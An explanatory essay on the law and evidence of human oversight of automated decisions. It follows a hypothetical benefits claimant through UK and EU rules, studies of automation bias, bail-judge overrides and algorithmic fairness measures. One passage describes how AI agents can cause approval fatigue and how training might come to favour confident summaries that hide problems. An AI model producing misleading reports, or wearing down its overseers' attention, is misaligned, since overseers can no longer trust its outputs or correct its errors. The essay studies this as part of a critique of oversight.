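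Petrie would benefit from an exception in Article 22B, which still prohibits solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, unless certain conditions are met. Her agency would need either her explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. A contract can also provide the basis, but she has none with the agency. The agency may well have a legal basis, because section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already lets "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make social security decisions. Parliament granted that power long before anyone could have shown that a computer's judgement of a disability claim matched an official's.

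Other parts of the Act require less human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision isn't entirely automated if the process includes an opportunity for someone to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody uses that opportunity. Police forces can sometimes leave out the four safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in particular cases. A government could use this power to either rule out or approve 90-second reviews.

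Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, points out that human review therefore has two functions. Review before a decision can stop it from being solely automated, and review afterwards is one of the safeguards a person can ask for if the decision was solely automated. If software refuses Petrie by itself, she is entitled to all four safeguards. Oddly, she loses the protection of Article 22C if an official is meaningfully involved, even if that official relies heavily on the software, although she keeps her ordinary right of appeal.

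In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) suggests filling this gap with an older rule of English law. (He is not the Huq who argues against a right to a human decision.) In a 1970s case about grammar schools in Tameside, the courts held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information he needs for a decision. Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should have to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. Under this rule, Petrie could ask whether anyone had checked how the software treats people with fluctuating conditions.

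She might not win. In a later dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that how much to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Samiul Huq thinks it can be, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less reasonable it is for the authority to know nothing about the system's reliability.

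### Presence is not involvement

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and members of the House of Lords, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. It recommends stronger data protection rules, a new AI Bill and a single regulator. The government isn't bound to follow these recommendations. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline for its reply.

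Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee also thinks a reviewer should be well informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output hasn't simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have enough time, and permission to act on her view.

No single law sets out a complete test of meaningful human involvement, but the rules and rulings together support one with five parts:

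| What there must be | Where it comes from | What it would mean for Petrie |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Article 14 of the AI Act; the Joint Committee | The official sees the medical evidence and why the software gave 10 points |
| Independence | The Joint Committee; Article 14's warning about automation bias | She forms her own view of the claim and doesn't just look for reasons to agree |
| Authority | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | She can award 13 points, and her manager won't penalise her for it |
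| Time | Crick; implied by the other requirements | She can read the file and call Petrie about her bad days |
| A way to contest the result | Article 22 of the GDPR; Article 22C of the UK GDPR | Petrie can send new evidence and get a fresh decision |

In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities similarly advised that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Uber case shows why the last row belongs in the test. The reviewers in Kraków, however able, had not heard the drivers' side, so they could easily have missed an innocent explanation.

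Time has the weakest legal basis, since none of these laws sets a minimum, but the other requirements achieve little without it.

The test concerns what the reviewer can do, so passing it is good evidence about procedure but very little evidence about outcomes.

### Forbid first, or permit and let people object?

EU and British law are both meant to distinguish real human involvement from a rubber stamp. If nobody was really involved, the decision is unlawful under EU law unless an exception applies, but usually lawful under British law if the safeguards are in place.

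The argument for prohibiting such decisions is that a prohibition makes the organisation justify its system before it refuses anyone, whereas a right to object relies on the people refused to challenge the decision. Many of them won't know that software made it, and the ICO accepts in its draft guidance that people in financial difficulty or with certain disabilities may find it harder to challenge a decision. An error in the software can also affect thousands of people before the first of them gets a hearing. Petrie lost her flat while she waited for a tribunal, and a right to contest the refusal would not have helped her pay the rent in the meantime.

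The French drivers' case is a reminder that a prohibition doesn't enforce itself. They complained in 2020, and the fine came six years later.

Those who would permit automated decisions can reply that a prohibition wrongly treats an accurate automated decision as more suspect than a careless human one. Software can decide faster, which matters to a claimant with no income. The ICO points out that software can also apply criteria consistently and in a form that an organisation can audit and improve.

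A prohibition also encourages pretence, because a company that can escape it by adding a person has a reason to add the cheapest one it can find. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that British employers now have an honest alternative. They can admit that nobody is meaningfully involved and provide the safeguards, or they can redesign the process so that somebody is.

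Under British law, an organisation can still try to avoid the safeguards by claiming that a person was involved, because they apply only to solely automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Organisations would gain much less from a token reviewer if the safeguards applied to any decision that AI strongly influences, as the right to an explanation does under Article 86 of the AI Act.

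EU and British law are closer in Petrie's case than their default rules suggest. Because her claim depends on health data, the agency would generally need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest under either system. The difference is larger for someone whose job application is rejected by software that uses no sensitive data. The employer would have to qualify for an exception in the EU, but would only have to provide the safeguards in Britain.

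Neither default depends on whether the software decides as well as the person it replaces. Britain's law on self-driving cars, by contrast, compares them with a careful and competent human driver. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but doesn't compare them with people. Somebody who would accept AI decisions only once there is proof could use the EU's exception for decisions that the law authorises. A parliament could authorise the benefits AI only for as long as published figures showed that it wrongly refused no more claimants than officials did, including among people with conditions like Petrie's.

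## Whether human overseers catch AI errors

An official can have all the information, authority and time the law requires and still miss the AI's mistakes. Her oversight justifies relying on the AI only if she notices and overrides its wrong outputs and leaves the correct ones alone. The last condition is easy to forget because overriding a machine looks conscientious.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. An official who wants to show that she doesn't simply approve everything reverses every tenth decision, regardless of the evidence. On average, 90 of her 100 reversals overturn correct decisions and only ten fix mistakes, so there are 180 errors instead of the 100 that would have remained had she approved everything. If all errors count equally, overriding improves the results only when more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong, which is hard to achieve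 when nine decisions in ten are right.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest two standards for successful oversight. One is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the other is that they do no worse than the person would unaided. The first is harder to meet when the AI is good, and the second when it is bad. A benefits agency needs to meet both because its AI may get worse over time.

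### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 German-speaking physicians to each classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI for every recording. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90 per cent were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the last.

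In the first block, the physicians got 81 per cent right with the AI's help, about nine points less than if they had copied its answers. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided physicians. In the last block, their accuracy fell to 58 per cent. Unaided accuracy did not decline, so the recordings weren't getting harder. Anyone who had realised that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by reversing its answers. Physicians using the AI did not beat both the AI and unaided physicians in any block.

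Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the number rose to 18.

Half of the physicians had to record their own classification before they saw the AI's, a technique psychologists call "cognitive forcing". In the last block, they got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had expected the technique to help, because someone who has already formed a view should find it easier to spot a bad recommendation. But these physicians had often reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they took disagreement as a sign that they themselves were wrong.

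The study is better evidence that people can overlook a failing system than of how often they would do so in a clinic. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants did not examine patients or see other test results. The AI's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, and in the last block the sounds no longer matched the pictures on the screen, so it is unclear which fault made the results worse. Real systems also rarely go from excellent to always wrong within an hour.

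Other doctors have also followed bad advice, an error known as automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the product look trustworthy, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

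Doctors can also ignore correct advice from an AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI flagged every case of a severely narrowed heart valve among 200 scans. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed about a fifth of these cases on their own and did only slightly better with the AI's help, often keeping the wrong diagnosis after the AI had given them the right one.

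### Better than the human, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It compares tasks scored in different ways by using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

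The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
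| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't recognize fake reviews might not know when the AI's recommendation about a review is wrong.

The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, using AI agents to find studies and extract the figures. In October 2026 it covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples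 of the agents' work, and the results varied widely between experiments.

Leaving out the AI-only test can mislead a government. Suppose officials used to get 80 per cent of claims right, and now get 86 per cent right with an AI's advice. The agency would announce that human oversight was working. But if the AI alone would have got 90 per cent right, letting officials make the final decision leads to 40 more errors in every thousand claims.

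An average can also hide new mistakes. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors classified deposits in neck arteries with and without a language model. With the model, their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21. But in 33 of their 800 readings, they were right on their own and wrong after the model advised them.

Most of this evidence comes from exercises rather than real decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting largely of theory and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Judges and caseworkers have more at stake than study participants, and they sometimes have information that the software lacks.

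### Judges who override

Bail judges in one large American city see a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain, which they may override. The law lets them consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, so the measure of success is fairly clear. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated this by relying on the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random and some judges release many more people than others. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people.

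Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The remaining tenth of the judges beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other defendants who posed little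 risk. An agency choosing overseers therefore couldn't rely on seniority and would have to measure how well each official's overrides turned out.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in about 25 per cent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions more accurate. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly because it would have required cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The judge was right to keep the final say here, but the trial involved only one judge, so it can't show much about judges in general.

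*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and finds little sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. The scores have had modest effects at most, and in Virginia their influence shrank over time. This counts against the idea that everybody defers to machines, but it may not hold for an official with 300 files to sign, who may lack a judge's status, independence and settled opinions about crime. Recommendations can also sway judges in close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions for borderline defendants by 30 to 40 per cent.

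Public pressure doesn't obviously make overseers better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their earlier behavior. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves, since a mistake is easier to defend when the algorithm also made it.

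### What a reviewer lends to a bad system

If overseers often fail, laws that rely on them may do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed the human's discretion, and a few required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, because having a human reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe.

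Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the score's accuracy and fairness, but thought judges could use their discretion to guard against these problems. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court's worries about its quality remain.

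Human oversight also lets an agency take credit for an algorithm and blame its staff for the algorithm's errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators became a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they took the blame for the system's failure.

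Some official guidance also treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the process is really automated. Green objects that this encourages overrides without making them better. He says an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs constant correction.

A later European experiment supports his doubts. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI that was sometimes designed to be fair. They followed the advice equally often whether or not the AI was designed that way, so their oversight did not filter out discrimination.

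Green would replace reliance on the individual reviewer with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. This would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency. But it could also leave claimants with careless human decisions for years while the agency gathered its evidence, so the agency should also publish its officials' error rates.

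Oversight does sometimes work. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Like the better bail judges, these workers had something to add to the algorithm's assessment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that they had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, while the tool condensed hundreds of items from official records into one score.

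### Losing the ability to check

Skilled overseers may lose their skill over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as machines do more by themselves, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill matters most.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at oversight. An agent may produce more plans and records than anyone can read, while repeatedly asking for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the underlying work, and newcomers may never learn it.

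They add that the damage could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries over ones that expose problems, and the confident summaries would make the next overseer less careful. At Joan Petrie's agency, the software might learn to describe a gap in her appointments as "consistent with recovery" because officials tend to accept that phrase without calling her.

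One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. They are probably right about this, but their evidence for lasting harm is uneven. It includes decades of research on automation, but also software developers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but they have not tested it.

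In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the usual picture of one person facing one machine is misleading. She thinks professionals' expertise depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by their decisions. An official might learn from a colleague that Petrie's doctor often stops seeing patients he can't help. A developer could tell her that the software penalises missed appointments, and Petrie could tell her about the bad days. If a confident score makes these conversations seem unnecessary, the official will lose the knowledge she needs to challenge the score. Banks offers a theory without an experiment, but the most successful field trial of oversight involved people talking to each other.

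### Where oversight has worked

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied American child protection workers, who have minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomly chosen group of the trial's 4,681 cases, the workers could consult an algorithm that scored a child's risk of going into foster care from 1 to 20. They could ignore the score, and they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

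Children in the group with the algorithm had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated no more families overall. The workers didn't simply pick the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history, which left more time to ask what had changed and whether an investigation would help. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

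Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical. They think it was important that the workers had information about the current allegation, which the algorithm didn't have, and that the workers decided in teams of about five. Results were also more equitable in larger teams, which fits Banks's view.

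Other remedies have had mixed results. Having people make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer didn't help with the heart sounds, though Green cites earlier experiments in which it did. He also reports that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 update, AI improved people's performance more when it explained its output, but that doesn't show that people using AI could outperform the AI working alone.

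An agency can't know whether its overseers are catching AI errors unless it tests them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among an AI's outputs and counting how many the overseer catches. An agency could add 20 wrong refusals to an official's files each month, making sure that none reached a claimant. If she missed most of them, she might need a break, different work or more training. They also suggest that overseers regularly do the task without AI to keep their skills. They admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

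Some errors are easier to see across many cases. An official who reads a few files can hardly notice that the software's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent, but an agency that tracks thousands of appeals could. Schlicker and colleagues similarly want hospitals and developers to share the job of watching for malfunctions.

The most promising design may be selective referral, in which the AI leaves people the cases they handle better and decides the rest. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 claimants have stable conditions and 200 have conditions that come and go. The AI gets 95 per cent of the first group right but only 70 per cent of the second, making 100 errors. Officials who telephone the claimants get 85 per cent of the second group right, so having them decide those 200 claims reduces the total to 70 errors. An agency with enough staff time to spend 90 seconds on every file could instead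 spend seven and a half minutes on each of the 200.

In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though they warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Only three experiments in their earlier analysis fixed that division in advance. Referral also depends on knowing where the AI is weak. If the agency has never checked the AI's accuracy on fluctuating conditions, it will refer the wrong claims.

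### Is the official adding anything?

Under selective referral, officials decide 200 of the 1,000 claims, and the AI decides the other 800 without human review. This is more transparent than asking one official to sign all 1,000, because it is clear which decisions are the AI's.

An official's review gives Petrie a reason to accept a refusal from the agency only if the official can tell the AI's mistakes from its correct decisions. If she would approve any output, the results would be the same without her, so the AI is already making the decisions.

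Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if an agency had enough staff to review every decision thoroughly enough to justify it as their own, they could make the decisions themselves and automation would be unnecessary. This goes too far, because the child protection workers made their own decisions and the algorithm still helped them by condensing records they had no time to read. But it is a fair criticism of any agency that promises both careful review and large savings in staff.

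The agency can escape the dilemma only by showing that its officials improve the results. It would have to compare officials alone, the AI alone and the two together on similar claims, with separate figures for people like Petrie. If the combination does best, the official's review is a good reason to accept the refusal, but Petrie would then be accepting a human decision made with an AI's help. If the AI does best alone, the agency might still keep an official so that someone answers to Petrie, provided it admits how many extra mistakes the official's overrides cause. Otherwise, the AI's decisions should be accepted only on the AI's own record, regardless of the official's signature.

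## What it means for an AI to be biased against human values

An AI's record can show how often it departs from a standard, but people have to choose the standard. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as "deviation from a standard", so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They note that women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, which is a statistical bias. Whether either difference is also a moral bias depends on why it exists and what distribution of jobs would be fair.

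### Three faults with one name

When people call an AI biased, they may mean that it makes systematic errors, that it treats groups unequally, or that it is biased against human values. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

Suppose the AI that decides disability claims gives people two points too few on average. Engineers correct this systematic error by adding two points to every score. They then find that the 80% of claimants with stable conditions get half a point too many on average, while the 20% with fluctuating conditions, such as Joan Petrie, get two points too few. The average error is now zero, but the AI treats the two groups unequally.

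The engineers adjust the scores again so that neither group gets too many or too few points on average. The AI could still have value bias, because the engineers used officials' past scores to decide which scores were correct. Those officials counted a task as manageable if the claimant could do it once, however much it hurt. If the law is meant to support people who can't do the task reliably, the AI reproduces the officials' mistake.

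*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes how a British medical school in the 1980s sorted applications with a program it had built from its own earlier admissions. The program may have been very good at predicting what the human selectors would decide, but it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the selectors had done so.

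Developers also make value judgements when they choose what the software should look for. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees has to decide whether "good" means selling the most or never being late. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, choosing punctuality disadvantages them, even if they are better at the job in other ways.

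Sometimes developers have to add one kind of bias to remove another. Danks and London imagine software that allocates health care in a population where the existing distribution is unjust. Its developers might deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they think should exist. This would bias the software relative to the actual population so that its decisions could be unbiased by a moral standard. A promise to remove "all bias" therefore makes little sense until somebody says which standard applies.

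### Why one number can't certify fairness

Even after an agency has settled what counts as a correct decision, it can't prove that its AI treats two groups equally by publishing a single figure. Statisticians call the result that a test looks for a "positive". Here the AI looks for claims that don't qualify, so a positive is a refusal. The relevant figures for each group are:

- the base rate, *p*, which is the share of claimants who don't qualify;
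- the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of qualified claimants whom the AI wrongly refuses;
- the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of unqualified claimants whom it wrongly approves;
- the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of its refusals that are correct.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these four figures are tied together:

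FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of *N* claimants, *pN* don't qualify, and the AI correctly refuses *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful ones. Dividing the number of wrongful refusals by the (1 − *p*)*N* claimants who do qualify gives the false positive rate.

Suppose 1,000 people with fluctuating conditions and 1,000 with stable conditions claim the benefit. Half of the first group and 20 per cent of the second don't qualify. In each group, the AI refuses 70 per cent of the unqualified claimants (so the false negative rate is 30 per cent), and 70 per cent of its refusals are correct.

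| | Fluctuating conditions | Stable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified claimants | 500 | 200 |
| Correct refusals | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongful refusals | 150 | 60 |
| Qualified claimants | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The agency's refusals are equally reliable in both groups, yet a qualified claimant with a condition like Petrie's is four times as likely to be refused as a qualified claimant in the other group.

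The agency can't remove this difference by adjusting the software. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 7.5 per cent while keeping 70 per cent of refusals correct, the AI would have to refuse only 17.5 per cent of the unqualified claimants in that group. It would then approve more than 80 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent of the unqualified claimants in the other group. The agency could instead raise the second group's false positive rate to 30 per cent by wrongly refusing 180 more people. This would make the groups more equal, but it wouldn't help anyone in either group.

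The conflict disappears if the base rates are the same or if the AI makes no mistakes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), which Goodman cites, proves a similar result for software that gives people a score instead of a yes or no.

Better evidence makes the conflict less serious, though. If the AI refused 95 per cent of unqualified claimants in each group and 95 per cent of its refusals were correct, the false positive rate would be 5 per cent for Petrie's group and 1.25 per cent for the other. Petrie's group would still face four times the risk, but the gap would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 3.75. An agency may therefore improve fairness more by asking claimants about their bad days than by arguing over formulas.

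### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, the risk score at issue in the Loomis case. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in 2016, reported that the score was biased against Black people, although its questionnaire doesn't ask about race. The journalists had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these figures, which count medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

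| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones, as the last row suggests. Chouldechova then showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score whose ratings are equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance in error rates with a stricter cut-off.

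*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The figures of 51 and 39 per cent are therefore probably too high. The error also affected the predictive values, but it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

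A deeper problem is that the records show arrests and charges, not crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that arrests depend on how the police work as well as on what people do. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the records will overstate how often Black defendants reoffend compared with white defendants. The formula would still hold for these figures, but its base rates would partly measure policing, and collecting more arrest records wouldn't solve this.

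### Which inequality to tolerate

Someone has to decide which of these inequalities matters. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and philosophers disagree about which measure captures it.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the only statistical measure that may be necessary for fairness. A risk score is calibrated if each score matches the actual rate of positives in every group, so that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive, for example. Hedden imagines that each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above a half. In room A, 12 coins have a 75 per cent chance of heads and eight have a 12.5 per cent chance. In room B, ten have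 a 60 per cent chance and ten have a 40 per cent chance.

If the coins land exactly as expected, ten people in each room get heads and ten get tails. The program wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten people who get tails in room A and four of the ten in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for one of the ten people who get heads in room A and four of the ten in room B. The program has treated nobody unfairly, even though its error rates differ between two rooms with the same base rate. The error rates differ because room B's coins are harder to predict.

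The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. But it applies less well to Petrie's case, because the program already has the best possible information about every coin, while the agency could learn more about her by calling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think software is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without making its predictions for others unreasonably worse. On this view, the agency has to explain why it didn't call.

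Calibration also has critics. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, won't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate.

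How much an error matters also depends on how the prediction is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that false positives among Black prisoners seem unfair if a high score keeps them in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services. Similarly, if Petrie's AI only decided which claimants an official should telephone, a false positive would take up 20 minutes of her time rather than take away her income, and a false positive rate of 30 per cent might be acceptable.

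Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and says that an algorithm's statistical properties usually have only a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Whether Petrie loses her flat after a wrongful refusal depends on how quickly the tribunal hears her appeal, which error rates don't measure. This is a good reason for the agency to count evictions too, but it still needs error rates to find out whose cases its software gets wrong.

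The agency can tell from its data how many more unqualified people it would have to pay to prevent 100 wrongful refusals, and which groups would benefit, but not whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. If the agency says it has "managed" the bias in its AI, someone has already made that judgement, perhaps without disclosing it.

### Whose values?

A judgement that an AI is biased against human values could rest on what people do, what they say, what they would endorse on reflection, or the outcome of a legitimate procedure. Research on self-driving cars shows that these standards can lead to different judgements.

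Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, describe a survey in which 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer cars that save the most lives in a crash. But participants rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50 out of 100, and their willingness to buy one that would sacrifice them at 19. A carmaker that inferred people's values from sales would program its cars differently from a carmaker that asked people what was right.

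The Moral Machine study, by Edmond Awad and colleagues, collected more than 40 million data points on whom a car should spare when it can't spare everybody. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favored people of high social status over those of low status, and people of a healthy weight over overweight people. The strength of these preferences varied by region. In a group of mainly Central and South American countries, for example, the preference for high status was nearly as strong as the preference for youth.

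John Harris attacked the study in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He takes its supporters to be arguing as follows:

1. Find out what "public morality" would prefer to happen in a crash.
2. Claim that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that cars programmed with them have the best solutions.
3. Presume that this agreement makes the preferences morally acceptable.
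4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle.

Harris thinks the argument fails at every step. His objection to the third step, that a widely shared preference can be wrong, is the most important for other AI decisions. If a survey found that most voters sympathized more with claimants who use wheelchairs than with those who have invisible pain, that wouldn't entitle the agency to take points from Petrie.

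Savulescu and colleagues agree with this part of the objection. They point out that, not long ago, people almost universally believed that women should be subordinate to men. But they disagree with Harris's conclusion that the survey data are useless. They argue that if policymakers ignored the public and followed moral theory, they would have to choose between conflicting theories. Policymakers would also risk "the tyranny of the unusual few" by relying on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, which seem to be just as sensitive to the wording of a question as the public's.

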